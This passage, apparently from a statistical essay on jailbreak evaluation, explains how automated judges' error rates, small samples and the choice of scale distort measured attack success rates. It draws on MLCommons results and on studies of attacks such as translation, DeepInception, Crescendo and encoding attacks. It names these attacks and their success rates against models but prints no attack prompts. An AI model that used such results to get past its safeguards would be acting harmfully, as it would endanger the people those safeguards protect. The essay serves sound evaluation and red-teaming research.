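The difference therefore shrinks to TPR − FPR times its true value. Judge error distorts the ratio much more, because the FPR adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

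If an attack raises the true success rate from 1% to 10%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% makes the tenfold rise look like a 2.3-fold one. Of 1,000 plain requests, 10 succeed. The judge catches 9 of them but also mislabels about 50 of the 990 failures as successes, so the judged baseline is 5.85%, and about 85% of the successes in it are false. Of 1,000 requests under attack, 100 succeed. The judge catches 90 of them and mislabels 45 of the 900 failures, so the judged rate is 13.5%.

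The next table separates the two kinds of error. The third column is for a judge that misses 10% of real successes but never mislabels a failure, and the fourth is for a judge that catches every success but mislabels 5% of failures.

| Measure | True value | Missed successes only | False positives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 9.0 points | 8.1 points | 8.6 points | 7.7 points |
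| Ratio | 10 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Odds ratio | 11 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Share of refusals overturned | 9.1% | 8.2% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

Missed successes don't affect the ratio of the two success rates, because they reduce both by the same proportion. False positives do the same to the two safe-response rates, so they don't affect the share of refusals overturned. These false positives correspond to the insects in Abbott's insecticide tests that would have died anyway.

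False positives distort results most when few requests actually succeed, because the judge then has many failures to mislabel. They also limit how safe a model can appear. If a judge mislabelled 1% of a model's answers as unsafe, a model that never gave an unsafe response would probably still miss MLCommons' top grade, which allows a rate of at most 0.1%.

### How accurate judges are

A TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% are close to the best that current automated judges achieve. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges from recent jailbreak research with human labels on two sets of responses. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from four models under five attacks, and JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses, none of them refusals, from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks.

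JADES did best on both sets. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. Its false positive rate was 5.8% on the first set and 3.9% on the second, and Mu's other figures imply true positive rates of about 90% and 92%.

The judge from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, gives a single overall verdict, and it did considerably worse. Its accuracy on the second set was 85.5%, but only 73 of the 330 responses were real successes, so a judge that labelled everything a failure would have been 78% accurate. Only 64.7% of the successes that the JailbreakBench judge reported were real. The published percentages imply that it identified 55 of the 73 real successes and mislabelled 30 of the 257 failures, for a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 12%. With those error rates, a true rise from 1% to 10% would be measured as a rise from 12.3% to 18.0%,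 or 1.5-fold.

The 64.7% also depends on the share of real successes in that set, which was 22%. If the same judge, with the same TPR and FPR, scored plain requests with a true success rate of 1%, only about 6% of the successes it reported would be real. A judge's accuracy or precision on a validation set is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on a baseline where almost every attempt fails.

In Mu's comparison, five of the six judges ran on the same language model, which makes the methods easier to compare but differs from how their developers released them. Each set of responses also comes from a team that built one of the judges (JADES, in the case of JailbreakQR), so that judge and the labels may share assumptions about what counts as success. Mu therefore gives more weight to results that hold on both sets, such as JADES's lead over the other judges.

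### When the attack changes the judge's errors

Disguising a request can change what a failed response looks like, and therefore how often the judge makes mistakes. Most failures on plain requests are refusals, which are easy to recognise. Failures under attack include garbled text, vague stories and answers to some other question.

Nguyen and colleagues' results for translation into rare languages are an extreme case. The table covers 150 cases (50 requests on each of three models), and its baselines are the summed results for plain requests.

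| Judge | Plain request | Translation | Difference | Ratio | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 12.7% | 96.0% | +83.3 points | 7.6 | 95% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 1.3% | 62.7% | +61.3 points | 47 | 62% |
| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria | 8.0% | 2.7% | −5.3 points | 0.33 | −6% |

Translation ranks first among the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Whether it appears to help the attacker at all depends on the judge. The search for refusal phrases gives the largest difference, but the classifier gives the largest ratio because it counted only 2 successes among the 150 plain requests.

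Judges may disagree because they apply different definitions of success, so disagreement doesn't prove that one of them is wrong, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. But it would be badly misleading to read the 96.0% as the share of requests that got harmful help, because the search for refusal phrases also counts as successes responses that only translated the request back into English.

Suppose, for illustration, that Qwen3's labels are correct and that the search for refusal phrases caught every success Qwen3 found. On plain requests, the search then counted 7 of 138 failures as successes, an FPR of 5%. Under translation, it counted 140 of 146 failures as successes, an FPR of 96%. By the formula, almost all of the 83-point gain would then come from the rise in the FPR.

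Qwen3 was less strict than the classifier on DeepInception, so it is not the strictest judge for every attack. It labelled 56 of 150 cases (37.3%) as successes, while the classifier labelled none. The attack's gain over the plain request is +29.3 points under Qwen3 and −1.3 under the classifier.

#### Errors grow with the number of attempts

The translation attack also had four responses per request, while the plain request had one. Extra responses give the attack more chances to succeed and the judge more chances to mislabel a failure as a success. If the judge mislabels each failed response independently with probability f, the chance of at least one false success in K failed responses is 1 − (1 − f)^K, the same formula as for real successes. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge that mislabels 1% of failures would report success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 responses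 to each, even if every response failed.

A useless attack with 50 attempts would appear to gain 38.5 points over a single plain response, which would have a judged rate of 1%. A matched baseline removes this false gain, because the plain request would also reach 39.5% with 50 attempts. The growth is probably slower than the formula suggests, because real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misreads one response to a request may misread similar ones. Still, a judge checked only on single responses can be much less accurate when it picks the best of many. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that selects a response.

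#### Errors that differ between models

The same problem can distort comparisons between models, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judged rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model's responses, against 90% and 30% on the second's. The judge's mistakes are mostly missed successes on the first model and mostly failures labeled as successes on the second.

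The example is hypothetical, but Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar real case. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that both of their judges often labelled a characteristic safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely saw with other models. Attacks that add nonsensical strings to a request may cause similar errors, because they can provoke incoherent responses that some judges count as successes.

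#### Attacks scored by their own judges

Researchers who develop an attack often choose the judge that scores it, which makes published rates hard to compare. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used 159 harmful requests to test five attacks that spread a request over a conversation. They first scored each attack with its own judge, then counted only the successes that three different judges all confirmed. These are their results on GPT-4o.

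| Attack | Own judge | All three judges | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | −43.4 points |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | −15.3 points |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | −69.2 points |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | −9.4 points |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | −21.4 points |

Foot-in-the-Door's success rate was about 13 points higher than Crescendo's when each attack's own judge scored it, but 47 points lower when all three judges had to agree. The two attacks whose success rates fell most were the ones whose own judges gave only a yes or no verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe such judges as more permissive.

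The second column also differs from the true rate. Requiring three judges to agree removes most false positives, but it also discards real successes that any one of them misses. If each judge caught 90% of real successes and their mistakes were independent, all three would confirm only 73%. The judge used during the attack may also have affected the result. An attack that stops as soon as its own judge reports success will stop too early if that judge is lenient, and stricter judges then score a conversation that might have gone further. Part of the 69-point fall could therefore come from early stopping.

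### Correcting for known error rates

If a tester knows the judge's TPR and FPR, rearranging the formula for the judged rate gives the true rate:

t = (judged rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the earlier example, (13.5% − 5%)/85% gives the true 10%, and (5.85% − 5%)/85% gives the true 1%.

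The correction is very sensitive to the FPR when the true rate is low. If the judge's real FPR were 4%, the judged baseline would be 4.86%, and a tester who still assumed an FPR of 5% would calculate a true rate of −0.2%, which is impossible. The correction also enlarges random error because it divides by TPR − FPR, which is less than 1.

#### A correction that fails

MLCommons publishes error rates for the judge in its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, so the correction can be applied to a real result. Maple and colleagues report that the judge labelled 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe (a TPR of 83.6%) and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe (the FPR). The judged rates of unsafe responses were 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack.

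- Plain requests: (11.08% − 37.9%)/45.7% = −59%
- Under attack: (18.65% − 37.9%)/45.7% = −42%

Both results are impossible. With an FPR of 37.9%, the judge would have labelled 37.9% of responses unsafe even if every response had been safe. It labelled far fewer, so the published FPR can't be right for the responses in the benchmark. If the judge is more likely to flag an unsafe response than a safe one, its FPR was at most about 11% for plain requests and 19% for disguised ones.

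The most likely reason is that the error rates come from a different mix of responses. MLCommons measured them on 859 human-labelled responses from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 models, while the benchmark used 264 requests and eight models. A judge's FPR is an average over different kinds of failure, so it changes with their proportions. If a judge mislabels 1% of plain refusals and 50% of vague or off-topic answers, its FPR is 38% when refusals make up a quarter of the failures and 6% when they make up nine tenths.

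The human labels are also uncertain, because one person labelled all but the first 40 responses. Nine reviewers labelled those 40 and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 37.9% figure may also be the share of unsafe verdicts that were wrong, which would be compatible with the judged rates, but Maple and colleagues explicitly describe it as a share of safe responses.

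The true gain remains uncertain without the judge's error rates on the benchmark's own responses. In this table, the TPR stays at 83.6% and the FPR takes several values, none of which comes from MLCommons.

| FPR, plain | FPR, under attack | True baseline | True attacked rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 13.3% | 22.3% | 9.1 points | 1.7 |
| 5% | 5% | 7.7% | 17.4% | 9.6 points | 2.2 |
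| 10% | 10% | 1.5% | 11.8% | 10.3 points | 8.0 |
| 5% | 12% | 7.7% | 9.3% | 1.6 points | 1.2 |

In the first three rows, the FPR is the same in both conditions. The true difference is slightly larger than the published 7.57 points and barely depends on the FPR, but the ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 8. In the last row, the judge makes more mistakes on disguised requests, and most of the gain disappears. Maple and colleagues argue that the judge was stable enough to grade models against one another, but they warn that its errors may vary between attacks, hazards, models and conditions, so they may not cancel.

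#### Measuring the error where it matters

A tester can avoid relying on judge error rates measured elsewhere by having people label a random sample of responses from each condition. Suppose the judge reports a 13.5% success rate on 2,000 attacked responses, and people label 200 of them. In that sample, the judge counts 27 successes (13.5%) and the people count 20 (10%). The judge overstates the rate by 3.5 points, so the corrected rate for all 2,000 responses is 10%. Repeating this for the plain requests gives a corrected baseline, and the gain is the difference between the two corrected rates.

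This method doesn't assume that the TPR and FPR carry over from another data set, but it needs many labels. With 200 labels, the judge's overall error can be estimated only to within a few percentage points, and a baseline near 1% needs far more. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend having people check the responses on which judges disagree. Those responses help explain the errors, but they can't provide an error rate on their own because they aren't a random sample. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack.

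### When one response changes the ratio

Small counts would make a ratio unreliable even with a perfect judge. In the MLCommons results for violent crimes, 16.67% of responses were unsafe under attack, compared with only 3 out of 192 at baseline, which gives a ratio of 10.7.

| Unsafe plain responses | Baseline | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 192 | 1.04% | 15.6 points | 16.0 |
| 3 of 192 (published) | 1.56% | 15.1 points | 10.7 |
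| 4 of 192 | 2.08% | 14.6 points | 8.0 |

Counting one response more or less, as a single judging error would, changes the difference by half a point but changes the ratio from 10.7 to 8 or 16. Maple and colleagues describe the 24 requests per hazard as the smallest sample in the benchmark and the easiest to enlarge.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For 3 out of 192, a standard method (the Wilson interval) gives 0.5% to 4.5%. Even if the attacked rate of 16.67% were exact, the difference could be anywhere from 12.2 to 16.1 points and the ratio anywhere from 3.7 to 31. The claim that attacks made unsafe responses to these requests much more common is well supported, but the range of ratios is too wide to support a specific figure such as ten times.

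An interval is also useful when the baseline is zero, which makes the ratio undefined. If a tester sees no successes in n independent responses, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. DeepInception raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 0 of 50 requests to 15 of 50 under the Qwen3 judge. The true baseline rate could have been as high as about 6%, so an attacked rate of 30% would be at least five times the baseline, with no upper limit on the ratio.

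#### Clustering by request

The interval of 0.5% to 4.5% is too narrow because it treats the 192 responses as independent. They form 24 clusters, each containing eight responses to the same request, and if one model answers a request, another is more likely to answer it too. If all 3 unsafe responses came from the same request, replacing it with a more typical one could have lowered the baseline to zero.

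A common approximation is to divide the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses in each cluster and ρ measures how closely responses within a cluster agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With eight responses per cluster and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor would be 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, and the 192 responses would carry about as much information as 80 independent ones. The interval for the baseline would widen to between 0.3% and 7.2%, and the ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 52. The real value of ρ can't be calculated from MLCommons' published totals.

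Testers who have the individual results can use a cluster bootstrap to estimate an interval for the gain. They draw 24 requests at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, keep all the plain and attacked responses to each request drawn, and recalculate the gain. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method treats the requests as a sample from a larger population and the eight models as fixed. To generalise to other models, testers would have to resample the models too, and eight is a small number to generalise from.

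### Using the same requests twice

Sending the same requests with and without the disguise gives paired results. Pairing can make a gain much more or much less certain, depending on how many requests change from failure to success and how many change from success to failure.

In the earlier example, two attacks both raise the success rate from 40 to 50 out of 100 requests. The first adds 10 successes and loses none, and the second adds 40 and loses 30. An interval that ignores the pairing is the same for both attacks, about −4 to 24 points around the gain of 10. An interval that uses the pairing is about 4 to 16 points for the first attack and −6 to 26 for the second.

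McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the requests whose outcome changed. If the attack had no effect, each of those requests would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The first attack's 10-point gain corresponds to ten heads in ten tosses. A result at least that lopsided, in either direction, has a probability of 2/1,024, or 0.2%, so the gain is strong evidence that the attack has an effect. The second attack's gain is also 10 points, but it corresponds to 40 heads in 70 tosses. A result at least that lopsided would occur about 28% of the time by chance, so the gain is very weak evidence of an effect.

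McNemar's test needs results for individual requests, which many papers leave out. Under the Qwen3 judge, Nguyen and colleagues' total successes fell from 12 to 4 with translation. They fell from 12 to 3 on Vicuna, rose from 0 to 1 on Llama 2, and stayed at 0 on Qwen3-8B. If all 3 translated requests that succeeded on Vicuna also succeeded untranslated, 9 cases got worse and 1 got better, and the test gives a p-value of 0.02. If none of them did, 12 got worse and 4 got better, and the p-value is 0.08. The published totals therefore don't show whether the 5-point loss is more than chance, and neither calculation allows for the three models answering the same 50 requests. The 83-point gain under the search for refusal phrases is far too large to be chance, but the judge makes it unreliable.

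### Variation between runs and settings

A confidence interval based on requests covers only one source of chance. Many attacks build their prompts with random choices, so rerunning the whole attack would produce different prompts and a different success rate. Sending each request 100 times within one run doesn't measure this variation, as Nguyen and colleagues note about their experiment.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks five times each, using a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) each time. For most combinations of attack, model and judge, the highest and lowest success rates were at most 20 percentage points apart, but for one they were 50 points apart. The comparison used only 10 requests, so each request was worth 10 points. If every request had an even chance of success on each run, five runs would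 typically span about 35 points by chance alone, so a spread of 20 points is unremarkable. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same across the seeds. The researchers advise averaging over at least three seeds when reporting an absolute rate.

They also found that a judge can disagree with itself. Language-model judges have a temperature setting, like the models they score, and above zero they may give different verdicts on the same response. When Monteuuis and colleagues counted a success only if ten judgements in a row agreed, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points. With the judge's temperature at zero, the fall disappeared, so the judge's randomness had caused all of it. Raising that temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Crescendo's rate under the ten-judgement rule from 86% to 32%. (The paper's introduction describes the effect of temperature as an increase, but its detailed results show a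 decrease.)

Monteuuis and colleagues interpret these falls as evidence that ordinary success rates are inflated. However, the ten-judgement rule discards real successes along with false ones. A judge that recognised a real success 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. A temperature of zero makes the verdicts repeatable, which removes one source of noise from a gain but does not correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

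The choice of settings can matter more than either kind of randomness. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested an attack that encodes the request under 36 settings on the open model Mistral-7B, using the same 100 requests each time. The attack succeeded 81% of the time at its best setting and 15.94% on average across settings. For PAIR, the best of nine settings reached 69% and the average was 39.7%. If plain requests succeeded 10% of the time, the encoding attack's gain would be 71 points at its best setting and about 6 points on average.

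To summarise this spread, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose dividing the gap between the best and average rates by the best rate, which gives 0.80 for the encoding attack and 0.43 for PAIR. The measure depends on which settings the testers include. Many of the 36 settings never succeeded, and adding more such settings would lower the average without making the attack less dangerous to someone who knows the best one. The average is more relevant to an attacker who has to guess.

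Choosing the best setting after the test also selects for luck. If 36 settings all had a true success rate of 50%, the best of them would typically score about 60% on 100 requests. Luck on that scale could easily account for a lead of a few points over a rival attack, but not for a gap between 81% and 16%. MLCommons avoided this problem by choosing its attack settings on about 15 separate requests. However, Qwen 2.5 7B was one of the three models used to compare settings and one of the eight in the final test, so Maple and colleagues warn that the gap they measured for that model may be too large.

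## Comparing models that start from different baselines

Suppose a tester sends the same 100 requests to two models, first in plain wording and then in disguise. The success rate rises from 2% to 20% on model A and from 40% to 70% on model B. The absolute gain is larger on model B (30 percentage points, compared with 18 on model A), but the relative gain is larger on model A (10 times the original rate, compared with 1.75 times on model B).

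| Measure | Model A | Model B | B's attacked rate if its gain had equalled A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 10 | 1.75 | 400% (impossible) |
| Odds ratio | 12.3 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Difference | 18 points | 30 points | 58% |
| Share of refusals overturned | 18% | 50% | 51% |

B's attack success rate ended at 70%. It would have ended at 89% if the attack had multiplied the odds of success on B by the same factor as on A, and at 51% if the attack had overturned the same share of refusals as on A.

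Someone who looks only at the ratio might conclude that the attack affects A more. That is a claim about the models, and it follows from the rates only if four premises hold:

- The tester measured both models in the same way.
- The chosen scale is one on which equally affected models would show equal gains.
- Neither model is so close to 0% or 100% that its rate can't register the effect.
- The requests that the two models still refuse are equally hard to overturn.

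Someone who looks at the difference and concludes that the attack affects B more needs the same four premises.

### Measuring both models alike

One objection is that an attack may work better on the model it was built for. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, built using the target model itself, from transfer attacks, built using another model. If the tester developed the disguise on B and then reused it on A, part of B's 30-point gain may come from tuning the disguise to B.

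MLCommons tries to prevent this by keeping any model it used to build attacks out of the final test. Maple and colleagues discovered one exception after they had collected the responses. One attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B, which was also one of the eight models under test, to generate its prompts. That attack supplied about one eleventh of Qwen's responses under attack. If Qwen's attacked rate is R, they calculate that leaving the attack out could lower it by at most (1 − R)/10, which is 6.5 points at an attacked rate of 35%.

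Judge errors that differ between models can also create a false gap. Even identical error rates can affect one model's ratio far more than the other's. If the judge marks 1.5% of failures as successes on both models, A's true ratio is 37 and B's is 1.78, because the errors make up most of A's few baseline successes but very little of B's 40%.

A tester can largely ensure that two models are treated alike by using the same requests, number of attempts and judge for both, and by collecting a sample of human labels for each. The tester also has to decide what equal treatment means for the attack. Sending both models identical prompts tests how they respond to one known attack, while spending the same effort on a new attack for each model tests how they hold up against someone who targets them. Either test can be fair, but the model that does better on one may do worse on the other.

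### Choosing a scale

Equal changes on one scale can be unequal on another, even without measurement error. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. For a driver who wants to arrive early, the time saved is the relevant measure.

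The right scale depends on how the attack works, and two plausible mechanisms lead to opposite conclusions about whether A or B was affected more. In one, the attack has the same chance of succeeding on every request the model would otherwise refuse. Equally affected models would then lose the same share of their refusals, so B was affected more, because it lost 50% of its refusals while A lost 18%.

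In the other, the model resists each request to some degree, and the attack lowers that resistance by the same amount for every request. If resistance follows a bell curve, the attack lowered A's by 1.21 standard deviations and B's by 0.78, so it affected A more. Most of A's refusals were far from the point where the model would comply, so overturning 18 of them took a larger reduction in resistance than overturning 30 of B's.

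#### The dispute in medicine

Medical statisticians have argued for decades about the same problem, which is how to measure a drug's effect in a trial so that the result predicts its effect on patients with a different baseline risk. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) reviews the dispute and proves several results about it.

One of their examples uses trials of blood pressure drugs to prevent strokes. Treatment multiplied the risk by 0.6 both in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and in patients with a baseline risk of 20%. The same ratio lowered the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and by 8 points in the second.

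Their other main example, borrowed from Huitfeldt, is Russian roulette. Each player has a one in six chance of dying from the game, but some would have died of other causes during the study period. Playing reduces the share of survivors to five sixths of what it would have been, whatever the baseline death rate. The absolute increase in the death rate is smaller when the baseline is higher, because the game can only kill people who would otherwise have lived. Likewise, an attack that overturned one refusal in six would add 16.3 points to A's success rate and 10 points to B's, although it acted on both models in the same way.

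Both examples are consistent with Sheps' rule, which uses different denominators for beneficial and harmful effects. Under that rule, a jailbreak's gain is the share of refusals it overturns, so the attack affected B more.

Colnet and colleagues show that mathematics alone can't determine which measure to use. For each of the usual measures, they can write a model of the outcome in which that measure separates the treatment's effect from the baseline within every subgroup. The difference has the advantage of being the only one that can also do this for the population as a whole.

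Two models with the same overall baseline can show different overall ratios even when an attack has the same relative effect on each type of request. Suppose an attack doubles the success rate on half of the requests and changes nothing on the other half. On a model with a baseline of 10% in both halves, the overall rate rises from 10% to 15%, a ratio of 1.5. On a model with baselines of 2% in the first half and 18% in the second, the overall rate rises from 10% to 11%, a ratio of 1.1, so this model looks much less affected. If the attack instead added 10 points in the first half and nothing in the second, the overall rate would rise by 5 points on both models.

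This result doesn't show that attacks add a fixed number of points. They can't do so at every baseline, since an attack that adds 18 points to A could not add 18 to a model that starts above 82%. In the roulette example, the difference depends on the baseline even within a subgroup, so its theoretical advantage doesn't help.

Sheps' rule doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes the effect goes in only one direction, but jailbreaks often cause some refusals while overturning others.

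The strongest reply to the objection about scales is therefore to run the same attack on many models with different baselines and look for a measure that stays roughly constant. If the attack overturned about half of the refusals on each of ten models, whatever their baselines, a share of 18% on model A would be a good reason to call A unusually resistant. This would not prove that the attack affected the ten models equally in some deeper sense, but it would give the comparison a tested standard. The share of refusals overturned was not constant across the MLCommons hazards, where it ranged from −3.3% to 15.3%.

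### Floors and ceilings

Models with very different chances of complying can have similar measured success rates near 0% or 100%. Two models that refuse all 100 plain requests have the same measured baseline, but one might comply once in 200 tries and the other once in a million. If an attack then raises both to 10%, their measured gains are equal, even though the attack made the first model 20 times as likely to comply and the second 100,000 times.

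At the other end of the scale, the 100% ceiling produces differences in gains that are not evidence about the models. A perfect attack takes every model to 100%, so it adds 98 points to A and 60 to B. Any sufficiently strong attack will therefore add more points to the model with the lower baseline. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe the reverse case in memory research. After a long enough delay, people forget nearly everything, however well they learned it, so those who learned more must lose more. This doesn't mean that they forget faster.

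Testers can reduce the problem by choosing requests and attacks that keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. They can also send more requests to distinguish a baseline of 0.1% from one of 2%. When rates approach 100%, it helps to report the share of refusals overturned, because a perfect attack scores 100% on that measure at any baseline.

These remedies don't remove the need to choose a scale. An attack that raises one model from 30% to 45% and another from 50% to 67% has the larger ratio on the first (1.5 against 1.34) and the larger difference on the second (17 points against 15), even though all four rates are far from 0% and 100%. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard floor and ceiling effects as symptoms of a deeper problem, which is that equal changes in a measured rate need not reflect equal changes in what it is supposed to measure. Attack success rates are bounded and based on yes-or-no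 outcomes, and Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list both features among the cases where differences between effects can appear or disappear depending on the scale.

### Requests that both models refuse

A refuses 98 of the 100 plain requests and B refuses 60. B's 60 may be harder on average than A's 98, because B has already answered the requests that were easiest to get past it. The attack's 18 extra successes on A could all come from requests that B answers without any attack. The attack would then have overturned none of A's refusals on requests that B also refuses, and the two shares of refusals overturned would describe different kinds of request.

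The natural approach is to compare the models only on requests that both refuse in plain wording. Both models start from 0% on those requests, so the one with the higher success rate under attack has the larger gain on any scale that can handle a baseline of zero.

In this example, the published totals are enough to settle that comparison. Since A refuses 98 requests and B refuses 60, at least 58 requests must be refused by both. Suppose it is exactly 58. The attack succeeds on 70 requests with B, and only 42 requests fall outside the shared 58, so at least 28 of those successes are inside. With A, the attack succeeds on only 20 requests in total, so at most 20 are inside. The attack therefore succeeds on at least 48% of the shared refusals with B and at most 34% with A. If the models shared 60 refusals, the limits would be 50% and 33%.

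Before relying on this result, the tester would need to resend the requests that both models refused, in plain wording, because B may have refused some of them by chance. The result also applies only to those requests, so it leaves out the ones that A refuses and B answers, which make A the safer model in plain use.

### Comparisons that hold on every scale

Some pairs of models can be ranked without choosing a scale. Suppose the attack raises the success rate on a third model, C, from 30% to 75%. C starts lower than B (40% to 70%) and ends higher, so it has the larger difference (45 points against 30), ratio (2.5 against 1.75), odds ratio (7 against 3.5) and share of refusals overturned (64% against 50%).

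The same is true of any scale that rises with the success rate. Let g be such a scale, and let the gain on it be g(a) − g(b). The difference uses the rate itself as g. The other three measures fit the same form after taking logarithms, which turn ratios into differences: g is log x for the ratio, log[x/(1 − x)] for the odds ratio, and −log(1 − x) for the share of refusals overturned. The proof compares the two ends of the ranges:

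- C starts no higher than B, so g(b) for C is no higher than g(b) for B.
- C ends no lower than B, so g(a) for C is no lower than g(a) for B.
- Subtracting a number that is no higher from one that is no lower gives a result at least as large, so C's gain is at least as large as B's.

If an attack raises both models' success rates and neither model's range contains the other's, either model can have the larger gain, depending on the scale. A's gain is larger on a scale that rises steeply between 2% and 20% and hardly at all elsewhere, while B's is larger if the steep rise is between 40% and 70% instead. This also holds when the ranges overlap, because the shared part adds the same amount to both gains, and a scale that rises mostly in the part belonging to only one model makes that model's gain larger.

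Agreement among the four usual measures is therefore a weaker condition than containment, where one range lies inside the other. In the MLCommons results, violent crimes (1.56% to 16.67%) had a larger gain than non-violent crimes (8.85% to 20.45%) on all four measures, but neither range contains the other. A buyer who rejects any system with an unsafe-response rate above 20% would change their decision only for non-violent crimes.

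#### Removable interactions

Psychologists call this the problem of removable interactions. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, as when an attack's effect depends on the model. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which recall fell between 5 and 20 seconds, and fell further in one condition than in the other. Loftus drew four curves that might relate the quality of a memory to the probability of recalling it. Two of them implied that people forgot faster in the condition with the larger drop, the third implied equal rates of forgetting, and the fourth implied that people forgot more slowly in that condition.

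The only interactions that remain on every increasing scale are those whose lines cross on a graph with one or the other of the two factors on the horizontal axis. With two models and one attack, this happens when the models change places under attack, which is the case of containment, or when the attack raises one model's rate and lowers the other's. An increase is still an increase on every such scale, so an attack that raises only one of the rates always helps the attacker more on that model.

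Interactions that are impossible to remove may be uncommon. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant simple two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, and classified only four as non-removable. They also gave 100 psychology students and academics a removable interaction, and only four recognised it as removable.

If one model's range from baseline to attack success rate contains another's, its gain is at least as large on every scale, but the ranking can still reverse when the baseline changes. In Chu and colleagues' results for the LAA attack, Llama 2 went from 31% to 88% and Llama 3 from 39% to 88%, so Llama 2's range contains Llama 3's. With the repeated baseline of 50 plain responses, Llama 2 goes from 72% to 88% and Llama 3 from 50% to 88%, which reverses the ranking.

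#### Learning more from a few assumptions

A tester who knows something about the scale can rank more pairs. Suppose the success rate rises with the pressure on a model along a curve that is steep at first and then flattens, like the curve for repeated attempts. Each extra point takes at least as much pressure as the one before. B gained more points than A, and over a higher range of success rates, so the attack must have put more pressure on B. Loftus shows that this kind of partial knowledge makes many interactions interpretable. This inference fails if the curve is S-shaped, like the one that follows from a bell curve of resistance, because such a curve is steepest in the middle.

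More conditions can also help. The next table recasts one of Loftus's numerical examples as success rates for three imaginary models.

| | Plain request | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Model Q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Model R | 50% | 70% | 90% |

No model's range contains another's, so any two of these models could be equally affected on some scale. But no single scale can make all three equally affected. If one did, each rate on that scale would be the sum of a score for the model and a score for the condition. R's rate under the weak attack is higher than Q's under the strong attack (70% against 65%), which means:

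R + weak > Q + strong

Q's plain rate is higher than P's rate under the weak attack (45% against 35%), so:

Q + plain > P + weak

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling Q and "weak", which appear on both sides, leaves:

R + plain > P + strong

R's plain rate would therefore have to be higher than P's rate under the strong attack, but the first is 50% and the second is 55%. So at least two of the models must differ in how much the attacks affect them. With real test results, this conclusion would follow only if the rates were precise enough to rule out chance as the reason for the 5-point difference.

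### Three questions about two models

Much of the disagreement about A and B disappears once the question is specific. If the question is which model is less safe under attack, the answer is B, because it complies with 70% of disguised requests and A complies with 20%. The baselines are irrelevant to this comparison, which assumes only that the tester measured both models the same way.

Comparing gains shows which model loses more of its safeguards, but the answer depends on the scale unless one model's range, from its baseline success rate to its rate under attack, contains the other's. A developer might make this comparison to find out whether training that works on plain requests also works on disguised ones. A's tenfold rise is a useful warning for its developer even though A remains much safer than B.

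If the question is which model is safer in use, neither rate is enough. Suppose that a share f of the harmful requests a model receives are disguised. Its overall rate of harmful responses is then:

(1 − f)b + f × a

Model A is safer than B for any share f of harmful requests that are disguised, because its attacked rate of 20% is below B's baseline of 40%. For other pairs, which model is safer depends on f. A model that goes from 5% to 60% under attack is safer than one that goes from 20% to 30% only if f is below one third. The overall rates are 10.5% and 21% when 10% of harmful requests are disguised, and 38% and 26% when 60% are. This share is also unlikely to be the same for both models, since people have more reason to disguise a request when the plain version fails.

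The number of harmful requests matters too. If A received 10,000 disguised requests a month and B received 1,000, A would give 2,000 harmful responses and B would give 700. Maple and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity, but a success rate counts every unsafe response equally. In the MLCommons benchmark, 24 requests about defamation have the same weight as 24 about indiscriminate weapons. Readers can't apply their own weights to a particular model, because MLCommons publishes hazard results only for all eight models together, having decided that its judge was too inaccurate to support separate figures for each model and hazard.

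### MLCommons' results by model

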